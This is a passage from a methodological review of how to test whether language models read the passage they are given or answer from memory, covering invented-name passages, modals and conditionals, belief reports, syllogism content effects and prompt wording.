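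Newer models may cope better with odd words. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are as a story unfolds, held up when the objects had made-up names or were improbable in the setting. The tests used objects in short stories, so the result may not carry over to questions about invented people and countries.

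*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models recognize mock politeness. The researchers renamed the characters in 170 scenes and left the dialogue and relationships unchanged. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, while a fifth, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its score. The four may have recognized the original characters by name and remembered the story, or they may have found the new names harder to follow. Either explanation could also apply to a result in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024), where GPT-4 Turbo's score at identifying how the people and things in a document are related fell from 28.4 to 21.6 after renaming.

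Using several sets of names helps separate these explanations. The researchers who renamed the characters used two sets, and Yan and colleagues repeated each kind of replacement five times. If the score varies a lot from one set of plausible names to another, the names themselves are affecting the result. If it falls by the same amount with every set, the model probably relied on its knowledge of the original names. Plausible names suit most tests better than random letters, whose strangeness adds a difficulty real readers seldom face.

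### What a new name does not hide

A passage can reveal its subject without naming it. Gu and colleagues give the example of changing Tokyo to "Torioka", which still sounds Japanese. They did not alter physical measurements but excluded them from the data, because a mountain 8,848 metres high is Everest whatever its name. Ordinary words can also reveal the answer. Their software did not treat "einsteinium" as a name because it has no capital letter, so a page saying the element is named after some invented scientist would reveal that the scientist is Einstein, and they removed such pages.

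Replacing real names with invented ones removes conflicts with what a model knows about a particular thing, but not conflicts with its general knowledge. FaithEval's claim that the moon is made of marshmallows would be just as absurd about an invented moon called Zorb, because it conflicts with general knowledge about moons.

Renaming can itself create conflicts with what a model already knows. SynthWorlds turns the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg into Yardley Raleth Quor and moves his dates forward 39 years, so that he is born in 1974 and receives an award in 2043. It also puts its version of Mumbai on a continent called Nystoria, although any model has learned the names of the real continents. The high scores on the invented pages suggest that these conflicts did little harm. But Google's Gemini 3 once dismissed genuine articles as forgeries because of their date, so a tester would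 do better to shift dates into the past, and to leave the names of continents alone unless they reveal the answer.

### Invented facts that models have learned

Invented passages stop being unfamiliar to a model once they are in its training data. Gu and colleagues mention MuSiQue, a 2021 question set designed to be unanswerable without the supplied documents. Llama 3.3 70B now has an F1 above 26 on it without those documents. MuSiQue uses real facts, which a model can learn from many places, but a published set of invented facts can also enter training data, together with its answers.

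Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, trained models on invented facts to study how models memorize. GPT-4o wrote outlines of made-up events, then news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about them, and finally questions. To check that the questions needed the documents, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each one with and without its document. Their multiple-choice tests used only the questions GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

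They then trained Llama and Gemma models on ordinary web text in which about one sample in twenty was an invented document. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose, even though the training data included none of them. Training on the web text alone produced no such gain.

Accuracy also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events left out of training. The models may have picked up the style of the documents, or these events may have overlapped with the training events more than the researchers intended. A model may therefore have an advantage even on unpublished passages if it has trained on others from the same generator.

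New test sets are cheap to make. Building both versions of SynthWorlds cost $372 in model fees, more than half of which went to checking that the renamed pages could not be recognized. A tester can also change the generator, the names and the kinds of event for each new set.

A closed-book check can show whether a model has already learned the invented facts, and its results are easier to interpret than they would be with real facts. When the answer is an invented name that does not appear in the question, a model that has never seen the passage should score close to zero, as the models in SynthWorlds did. Basmov and colleagues' questions need more care because their answers are often real phrases. A model asked what the Zogloxians fought for might guess "freedom", and some such guesses will be right.

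## Testing with passages that do not support the answer

When every passage answers its question, a model can score well by copying the phrase most likely to be the answer. A reading test therefore also needs passages that do not contain the answer, so that the model should abstain. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues added questions to SQuAD that ask for something the paragraph leaves out.

Basmov and colleagues kept the question and the tempting phrase but changed the surrounding sentence so that it no longer gives the answer. Suppose the passage is "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" and the question is what the Zogloxians fought for. The words "women's rights" are still there, but a reader who understands "might" will see that the text does not establish that the Zogloxians did so. Claim checkers need the same skill, because one that overlooks "might" will report that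 a source confirms something it only presents as possible.

A test with only passages that do not support the answer would be just as easy to beat, since a model that always replied "None" would get full marks. Basmov and colleagues used 50 plain statements and 250 altered ones, so always abstaining would earn 83 per cent overall and always copying the phrase would earn 17 per cent. The scores on the two kinds of passage are therefore only useful when compared.

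### Five ways to cancel an answer

Basmov and colleagues made five altered versions of each of their 50 invented passages. The table gives an example of each change, with the two conditionals slightly reworded.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. |
| Expression of doubt | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. |
| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. |
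| Conditional, with the phrase in the if-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, their society might have been fairer. |
| Conditional, with the phrase in the main clause | If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. |

Modal verbs such as "might", "could" and "may" are used here to express how plausible something is. The conditionals are what grammarians call unreal, meaning that they describe a situation the speaker treats as untrue or unlikely. To understand either form, readers have to consider a situation other than the actual one. Linguists call this ability modal displacement, and children acquire it early in every language.

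The researchers did not change the questions. If they had asked "What might the Zogloxians fight for?", the passage with "might" would have answered it.

### The errors that remain without memory

No model has prior knowledge of the Zogloxians, so a wrong answer about them cannot come from a knowledge conflict. The models answered almost every question about the plain invented statements correctly but did worse on the altered ones.

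All the models except Mixtral handled simple negation well, though not quite as well as plain statements. "It is unlikely that" lowered most models' scores, especially those of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, but GPT-3.5 did well, particularly with one of its two prompts. Every model's score fell dramatically on modal verbs and conditionals, and modal verbs were the hardest. Basmov and colleagues suggest that scores for expressions of doubt fall in between because "unlikely" combines negation with possibility, so one model may treat it like "not" and another like "might".

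They then examined ChatGPT's errors by hand. In 94.64 per cent of them, it ignored the cancelling words and answered as if the passage were a plain statement. For example, one passage described what the Zogloxians would have fought for in a progressive society, and ChatGPT gave "Women's rights" as what they did fight for.

This looks like ordinary misreading, though the reply format may account for part of it. The prompts asked for the shortest possible answer or a phrase copied from the text, so a model could not reply "possibly women's rights". Someone who knows only that the Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights could reasonably give that as a best guess. This explanation is weaker for the conditionals, which imply that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. The models were also able to answer "None", and did so correctly on most of the negated passages. Basmov and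 colleagues found that most models improved when a second prompt asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer, so some of the errors came from overlooking the word rather than from an inability to understand it.

### Right for the wrong reason

Basmov and colleagues made the same five changes to their supported and contradicting passages. For example, bigos is a Polish stew, so "Bigos could have been a stew" is the supported version, "Bigos could have been a cake" is the contradicting one, and "Zorg could have been a stew" is the invented one. The right response to all three is "None". A context-faithful model would do equally well on each, because what it learned about bigos in training should not affect its answers.

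Compared with their scores on the invented versions, most models scored lower on the supported versions and higher on the contradicting ones. The gaps were widest for modals and conditionals. Memory had almost no effect on how Mixtral, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4 with one of its prompts handled plain statements, so a test using only those statements would have made them look context-faithful, but memory affected all three on the hypothetical passages.

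The supported versions score lower because the phrase in the passage is also the answer the model remembers, so the model is more likely to give it even though the rest of the sentence cancels it. For example, it is true that bigos is "a stew", but the passage does not support that answer.

Models score higher on the contradicting versions because a clash with memory triggers abstention. Abstaining loses a mark on a plain statement such as "Bigos is a cake" but earns one on "Bigos could have been a cake", whether the model abstained because it understood "could have been" or because it did not believe that bigos is a cake. Basmov and colleagues describe models as frequently "right for the wrong reasons" on these passages. The higher score therefore doesn't show better reading, and the invented version gives a better estimate of how often a model notices the words that cancel the statement.

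The researchers also classified 2,880 responses to the supported and contradicting passages by hand. Ignoring the cancelling words was still the most common mistake on the altered passages, at 48.25 per cent. On the contradicting passages, 22 per cent of the errors were answers from memory. For example, a model given "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now" replied "Euro".

Memory answers were most frequent after negation. This makes sense because "The Deutsche Mark is not the currency of Germany" does not identify the currency, and a model may supply it from memory. A model that does so has probably taken the "not" into account, since otherwise it would have answered "Deutsche Mark". Its answer is scored as wrong because it goes beyond the text, even though the model may have interpreted the sentence correctly.

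### The order in which a model may decide

These errors fit the sequence of decisions in Basmov and colleagues' working hypothesis. In that hypothesis, a model that classifies the text as answering the question, rightly or wrongly, gives that answer if it matches its memory and tends to abstain if it doesn't. A model that classifies the text as giving no answer searches its memory for one. If it finds none, as with the Zogloxians, it abstains. If it finds one, it either abstains or gives that answer.

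The hypothesis can be written as a short calculation for passages where abstaining is right. Three quantities are enough:

- n is the share of passages on which the model notices that the text gives no answer.
- q is the share of those on which it gives a memory answer anyway.
- a is the share of the remaining passages, the ones it misreads as answering the question, on which it abstains because the phrase clashes with its memory.

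Invented score = n

Supported score = n(1 − q)

Contradicting score = n(1 − q) + (1 − n)a

The table shows the consequences for two made-up models. The first usually abstains when a passage conflicts with its memory, and the second usually does not. Both detect 95 per cent of negations and 40 per cent of modal verbs.

| Model and passage | n | q | a | Invented | Supported | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
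| First model, negation | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| First model, modal verb | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Second model, modal verb | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

In the first model, a clash lowers the score on negation and raises it on modal verbs. When the model detects nearly every negation, the clash prevents few errors from misreading, and the model's answers from memory lower its score. When it misses most modal verbs, the clash prevents many such errors. Basmov and colleagues found the same reversal. The models they tested did best on negated passages when the names were invented, and most of them did best on modals and conditionals when the content contradicted what they had learned.

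The second model in the table resembles LLaMA 2, the one exception to the trend. LLaMA 2's contradicting score on hypothetical passages was about the same as its invented score or lower. When a passage clashed with its memory, it abstained less often than the other models and more often gave the memory answer, which made up 30 per cent of its errors. Basmov and colleagues conclude that LLaMA 2 differs in how it responds to a conflict, not in how well it reads. A tester who had only the contradicting scores from the table would think the first model understood "might" much better than the second, though both are equally bad at it.

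The calculation also shows a gap in the hypothesis. With a low n, the supported score should be only slightly below the invented one, because the model gives a memory answer on just a few of the passages it reads correctly. Yet the models did worst on supported passages when these were hypothetical. To explain this, n must be lower when the phrase is familiar, which means that agreement with memory makes a model more likely to overlook the cancelling words. If so, memory affects the reading as well as the choice of reply, and the two are harder to separate than the sequence of decisions implies.

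### Modal verbs and conditionals in later models

These experiments used models from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Later studies have tested modals, conditionals and reported beliefs in other ways, and their findings are indirectly relevant to the 2023 results.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, "The economy might not recover quickly" follows from "It is not certain that the economy will recover quickly". But if a painting is possibly not authentic, it does not follow that anyone knows it to be a fake. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 93.75 per cent of the 480 problems about certainty and possibility right when asked directly. So at least one model of that period could usually distinguish "might" from "is" when the question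 was about that difference. Unlike the Zogloxian questions, these problems did not require the model to take account of the word unprompted while looking for an answer.

Ozeki and colleagues wrote a second set of problems, about obligation and permission, with three kinds of content. Congruent problems fit common sense, and incongruent ones contradict it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Nonsense problems use made-up words such as "flibbertigibbet". GPT-4o scored 94.0 per cent on the congruent problems, 87.3 on the nonsense ones and 72.3 on the incongruent ones. The logical forms were the same, so the 22-point difference between congruent and incongruent problems comes from the content.

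Ozeki and colleagues report one exception, Microsoft's Phi-4, for which they give 88.0 per cent on incongruent problems and 75.9 on congruent ones. These two figures seem to be swapped. The other models' percentages imply that there were 220 incongruent, 200 congruent and 220 nonsense problems, and Phi-4's overall score of 82.5 per cent matches those counts only if its two figures are swapped. If they are, all five models did better when the content agreed with common sense.

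A tester who uses conditionals also has to check which part of the sentence is hypothetical. "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" does not establish that anyone will pick John up, but most readers will conclude that he has a sister. Linguists call this kind of background assumption a presupposition. A model that abstains when asked whether John has a sister is arguably wrong.

Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people and four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate how likely such presuppositions were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 7. The 90 sentences varied in how closely the if-clause was related to the presupposition. Being a scuba diver makes it more likely that John owns a wetsuit, but flying to London does not make it more likely that he has a sister. The models agreed with people to varying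 degrees, and those whose ratings were closest to people's often gave incoherent reasons for them. The finding about reasons is less secure than the ratings, because another model judged the reasons and agreed with two linguistics students on only 79 per cent of a sample of its judgements. Readers rely partly on their knowledge of the world to decide what a conditional leaves open, so a test writer should ask only about the part that the "if" clearly cancels.

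### Reported beliefs

A passage can also attribute a claim to someone without endorsing it. If a text reports that Smith believes the Deutsche Mark is Germany's currency, it answers a question about Smith's belief but not one about Germany's currency. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested questions about what someone believes. In the simplest version, the user states "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same claim. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true.

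The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2 per cent when the user's belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before replying, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Lack of knowledge does not explain these drops, since according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the newest models in the study were over 90 per cent accurate at telling true claims from false ones.

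Models did much better when the belief belonged to someone other than the user. The leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine* gives an accuracy of 80.7 per cent on third-person belief tasks and 54.4 per cent on first-person ones. The more likely reason is that models treat a user's false statement as something to correct, since a model that did not understand the word "believe" should have trouble with both. Reading tests usually report what third parties believe, so the third-person figure is more relevant to them.

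Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test on ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. They used 500 true and 500 false claims and measured the gap between each model's accuracy on the two sets. A positive gap means the model was better at confirming the user's belief when the claim was true.

| The user's wording | Average gap (percentage points) |
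|---|---|
| I vaguely remember that … | +50 |
| I am certain that … | +49 |
| I believe that … | +28 |
| I seriously doubt that … | −14 |

The reversal in the last row fits a model that checks the claim and then answers whether the user's doubt is justified. When a user seriously doubts a true claim, the model may reply "No", meaning that the user has no reason to doubt it. When the claim is false, the model says "Yes" because the doubt is justified.

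The models' written reasoning supports this. Another language model sorted a sample of it by strategy, and 43 per cent of the responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those responses were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the others. The wording of the prompts could also explain this gap, if some wordings both invite fact-checking and are hard to answer. So Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to fact-check. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. With an instruction to fact-check instead, it fell to 37.2 per cent.

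Because one sentence recovered so much accuracy, the models must have been able to understand the user's statement in most of these cases but answered a question about the world instead of the text, as with "The Euro". A weakness of the test is that the right answer is always "Yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score 100. The gap between the scores on true and false claims is therefore better evidence than either score alone.

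Progress between 2023 and 2026 was uneven. Results such as GPT-4o's on certainty and possibility make it unsafe to assume that current models cannot understand "might", but in 2026 open models still confused what a text reports with what is true. None of these studies tests abstention on hypothetical passages, so a tester who wants to know how a current model handles the passage about the Zogloxians has to run that test.

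### Believable conclusions in logic tests

Syllogisms produce the same confusion. The solver sees two premises and a conclusion and has to decide whether the conclusion follows. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whether or not any of them is actually true. Since the 1980s psychologists have known that people tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They call this belief bias, and language model researchers often call it the content effect.

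A logic test of this kind is close to a reading test. The premises are the passage, and judging an argument invalid resembles abstaining. Crossing validity with believability gives four cases, each with a counterpart among Basmov and colleagues' passages. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

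| Argument | Valid? | Believable? | Counterpart in a reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | yes | yes | Bigos is a stew. |
| All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. | yes | no | Bigos is a cake. |
| All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | no | yes | Bigos could have been a stew. |
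| All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. | no | no | Bigos could have been a cake. |

A solver who goes by belief gets the robins and the mice right and the whales and the roses wrong.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms in four versions each. Two of the versions replaced the real terms with made-up ones such as "blargs" and "zimons", which serve the same purpose as the Zogloxians in tests of reading. They defined bias as accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on arguments where they conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B had a bias of less than two points and were at least 99 per cent accurate overall. The average bias across the 14 models was 10.8 points, and Llama 3.2 3B had the largest, at 46.9.

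The largest figures probably reflect a habit of rejecting arguments more than an effect of belief. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so 122 of the 160 arguments count as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they clash. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points even if it had no beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16 per cent of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite habit, accepting 93 per cent of the valid arguments and many invalid ones, and its bias was minus 13.7 points.

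Comparing a model's verdicts on the real and nonsense versions of the same argument avoids the labelling problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on both versions 99.2 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 75.6 per cent of the time. However, a model that rejects every argument would also score perfectly on this measure.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a better measure. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. They then compared believable with unbelievable conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments:

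content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, believable − accuracy on valid, unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid, unbelievable − accuracy on invalid, believable)]

A model that rejects every argument scores 0 per cent on all valid arguments and 100 per cent on all invalid ones, so both differences and its content effect are zero. A model that judges only by belief has a content effect of 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two models, each asked for a verdict both directly and after reasoning step by step.

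| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5 32B, direct | Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | Qwen3 14B, direct | Qwen3 14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

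When Qwen2.5 answered directly, an unbelievable conclusion lowered its score by 39 points on valid arguments, and a believable one lowered it by about 31 points on invalid arguments. Reasoning step by step removed most of the effect in both models, which suggests they could work out the logic but did not always do so before answering.

A reading test can use the same formula, with answerable passages in place of valid arguments. Suppose a model scores 1.00 on plain statements that its memory supports and 0.70 on those that contradict its memory, and 0.36 and 0.54 on the corresponding passages with "might". If the tester pools equal numbers of both kinds of passage, the averages are 0.68 for supported and 0.62 for contradicting content, and memory seems to matter little. The formula gives ½ × (0.30 + 0.18) = 0.24. Pooling hides the effect because a clash with memory lowers the score on plain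 statements and raises it on passages with "might".

### A shared task on the content effect

SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language software, held a competition on this problem in early 2026. Its Task 11 asked systems to judge syllogisms by logic alone. According to SemEval, two of the task's four parts were in English and two covered twelve languages, and half of the parts added irrelevant premises that systems had to ignore. One training example argues, in effect, that not all canines are fish, that no fish are mammals, and that therefore every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the data for the basic English part contained 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability.

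The organizers' content effect is the average of two differences. One compares believable with unbelievable arguments of the same validity, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues do. The other compares valid with invalid arguments of the same believability, which picks up a habit of accepting or rejecting. A system that called everything invalid would have a content effect of 50 points here and zero by Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula. The final ranking used:

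combined score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

with accuracy in per cent and the content effect in percentage points.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) entered the competition and found this score unreliable, as they report in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each of the four groups, so one mistake lowers a group's accuracy by about two points and makes the content effect about one point. A system that gets 190 of 191 right therefore has a combined score of about 58 instead of 100, although a single error cannot show a bias.

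To find out how much content effect chance alone produces, Kartáč and colleagues simulated systems that were equally accurate on all four groups. For accuracy *a*, written as a fraction, and *N* syllogisms in each group, the expected value is roughly:

200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ (π*N*))

At 98 per cent accuracy this comes to 2.3 points, enough to cut the combined score to about 45. Only four entries in the basic English part had a content effect that chance could not explain.

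Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, put the English syllogisms directly to Gemini 3 Flash, which got 98.43 per cent right with a content effect of 2.13. By the same calculation, an unbiased system with that accuracy would be expected to show about 2.0. The team saw signs of belief bias in two invalid but plausible arguments that the model accepted, but two errors are too few to show whether it is biased. To avoid such bias, they had the model rewrite each argument with letters in place of its terms, as in "All B are A", and used a simple program to check the form. This method got every English syllogism right.

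Kartáč and colleagues used a similar method with a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B. When the model judged 500 training syllogisms directly, it was 84.2 per cent accurate, with a content effect of 14.7. When it only translated the sentences into logical notation and a theorem prover determined the verdict, accuracy was 95.8 per cent and the content effect 2.3. Ten of the 21 remaining mistakes were due to wrong labels in the data. Translating the whole argument at once worked as well as translating one sentence at a time, so seeing a believable conclusion did not make the translation worse. But when the team gave the model its own formulas and asked it for the verdict, accuracy dropped to 79.2 per cent and the content effect rose to 20.2. The model could evidently read the sentences well enough to translate them, and it made most of its errors when deciding what followed from them.

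## Choosing the task and wording the instruction

Scores on reading tests also depend on the task and the wording of the question. Changing either one can change the score a lot, even when the passage and the model's belief stay the same.

### One passage, five tasks

*Task Matters* compares five tasks built on the same facts. The table shows each task applied to the Deutsche Mark passage, for a model that would answer without the passage that Germany uses the euro.

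| Task | What the model has to do | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Return the sentence that answers the question, word for word | "The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now" |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage and ignore memory | Deutsche Mark |
| Memory only | Answer from memory and ignore the passage | the euro |
| Both sources | Combine the passage with memory | both currencies |
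| Two passages | Answer from one passage that agrees with memory and one that contradicts it | both currencies, with the disagreement |

A model that always replied "The Euro" would get full marks on the memory-only task and none on the passage-only task.

The researchers used supported passages and two kinds of contradicting passage, plausible and implausible. One question asks what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that ejected boulders made them, a plausible contradicting passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one attributes them to an alien dance party. The plausible passages came from existing collections of questions that have more than one acceptable answer, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones. The models chose from four options in every task except the copying task.

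The table shows the results for the five open models. The copying scores are word-overlap F1 and the passage-only scores are accuracy, so it is more useful to compare kinds of passage within a task than to compare scores across tasks.

| Model | Copying: supported | Copying: plausible | Copying: implausible | Passage only: supported | Passage only: plausible | Passage only: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
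| Mistral 7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

A contradiction never lowered a copying score by more than four points, and all five models copied best from the implausible passages. On the passage-only task, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its knowledge. OLMo 2 13B's results mean little, because its score of 25.9 per cent on supported passages is close to chance.

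The sixth model, GPT-5.2, lost about 31 points on the passage-only task between supported and implausible passages. The paper calls this the largest loss, but in its own figures Qwen2.5 14B lost 46. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 33.7 per cent with plausible passages and 71.8 per cent with implausible ones. It therefore made too little use of passages it had to use and relied on passages it had to ignore. Someone who ran only one of these tasks could conclude that the model relies on passages too little or too much, depending on the task.

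### What correct copying shows

Suppose a model is asked which sentence in a passage answers a question and copies out the one about the Deutsche Mark, but picks "the euro" when asked the question itself. It evidently found the relevant sentence, and the passage was the same both times, so neither a failure to find the sentence nor a garbled or difficult text explains the wrong answer. Most likely, the model then answered from memory. The two responses together are stronger evidence of this than a low score on passages that contradict the model's memory, because a low score could also mean that the model never found the sentence.

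Copying does not prove understanding, though, because a model can often pick the right sentence by matching words. One question in the experiment is about the most common occupation of "the residents of Kodimunai", and the sentence to copy contains the same phrase. A model could also copy "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now" perfectly and still overlook "may". The copying scores are also a rough measure. By exact match, the five open models scored below 2 per cent on supported passages, so the text they returned was nearly always longer or shorter than the reference sentence.

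*Task Matters* reports a check on questions that a model had already handled correctly. According to the main text, the researchers kept questions on which the model had copied correctly, but the appendix says they kept questions that it had answered correctly when the passage supported its memory. On those questions, three small models were 63 to 88 per cent accurate with plausible contradicting passages and 51 to 78 per cent with implausible ones.

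If the appendix is right, the check is weaker than it looks, because a model can answer a supported question from memory. A tester can get stronger evidence by selecting the questions for which the model copied the right sentence from the contradicting passage, then counting how many of its wrong choices were the answer it had from memory.

### The wording of the question

Even when the task is only to answer a question, its wording can determine which source the model uses. *Memory vs. Context?* repeats an experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) with 31 open models, from early GPT-2 to Qwen3 32B. In each prompt, the researchers state something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. They ran 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and smaller sets about athletes, books, companies and languages.

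They then kept the false statement the same and tried five ways of asking. With an ordinary question, Qwen3 14B never gave the memory answer. When the prompt instead ended with "The capital of Poland is" for the model to complete, it gave the memory answer 71 per cent of the time, and with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" it did so 95 per cent of the time. The rate changed by similar amounts in other modern models, but by only 7 to 16 percentage points in the GPT-2 models.

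The "Of course" version is arguably a different question. After a false statement, those words sound like the start of a correction, and a person who understood every word might well finish with "Warsaw". The 95-point swing therefore shows how easily wording can change which answer seems called for, and is weak evidence about reading comprehension. The researchers also gave the models raw text to continue, without the formatting that chat products add, and allowed only ten tokens (word fragments) of output, so the swings in a chatbot could be smaller or larger.

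The text between the false statement and the question matters too. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated it made all 31 models give the passage's answer more often, by 1 to 57 points, with a median of 19. This agrees with what Xie and colleagues found with convincing passages. Irrelevant text sometimes had a similar effect. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells after the false statement raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B followed the statement from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it for many of the Qwen3 and Ministral models, by as much as 39 points. When the irrelevant text came before the statement instead, Pythia 2.8B's rate was 41 per cent. A tester who compares a short contradicting passage with a long supported one may therefore be measuring the effect of length or position.

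A model can also choose an answer from the text without understanding what the text says. When the researchers changed the statement to say that the capital is *not* London, the smallest Pythia model chose London about as often as before, while the largest chose it 42 points less often. A test using only the original statement would have made the smallest model look faithful to its context.

### The wording of the passage

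Models respond differently to a false claim depending on whether the writer asserts it, suggests it or merely reports it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false facts in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 open models. They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, and counted a reply only if the two answers were consistent.

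Models accepted the false claim more readily than average when the text gave a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), cited an authority, used formal language or was worded as if for a child. They accepted it less readily when the text used "might", attributed the claim to someone's brother, phrased it as a question or put it in a counterfactual. Much of that second pattern is correct reading, since "My brother believes the capital of France is London" does not make London the capital. A tester who treats such passages as plain assertions, and counts every answer from memory as a failure to follow the text, will mark correct reading as wrong.

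### Size and post-training

In the 31-model replication, larger models gave memory answers more often. The rank correlation between size and memory answers was 0.53 over all topics, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation exists partly because small models recall fewer facts. The Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the set, so they had no memory answer to give. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors and company founders, and below 0.5 for capitals and official languages, which all but the smallest models recalled well.

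Du and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping every fact a model did not already know. Their larger Llama and Gemma models still followed the text less than the smaller ones, so the smaller models' lack of knowledge does not explain the whole effect. The Qwen3 models with post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) followed the text at a high rate whatever their size.

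Post-training has no consistent effect. In the replication, it lowered the share of memory answers by 13 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3. On questions about book authors, it lowered the share by 60 points in Qwen3 8B and raised it by 62 in Ministral 8B. Du and colleagues found that post-trained models mostly followed the text less than their untuned counterparts, but Qwen3 8B was an exception and followed it 18 points more. A tester therefore cannot assume that a base model's result holds for the assistant built on it, even when their names are nearly the same.

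### Whether the model has already answered

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that many contradictory findings come from comparing different set-ups. It proposes that the main factor is how convincing the document is when the model sees only one document, how well the model knows the fact when it has already given its own answer or another passage supports that answer, and what the task requires when the instruction names the source to use.

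The experiments used five models and 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When a one-sentence false document accompanied the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the document's answer 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98 per cent. When the models first answered without the document and saw it in the next turn of the same conversation, the rates fell to 85 per cent for Claude and 84 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 followed the document on 95 per cent of the obscure subjects and 71 per cent of the famous ones. Merely telling GPT-5.5 in a single prompt that it had previously given its answer had almost no effect.

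The comparison is imperfect because the later turn also announced that a new source disagreed. Still, it gives testers a practical reason to run the closed-book check in a separate conversation. Asking for the model's belief and then showing the passage in the same chat may create resistance to the passage that users pasting in a document would not encounter.

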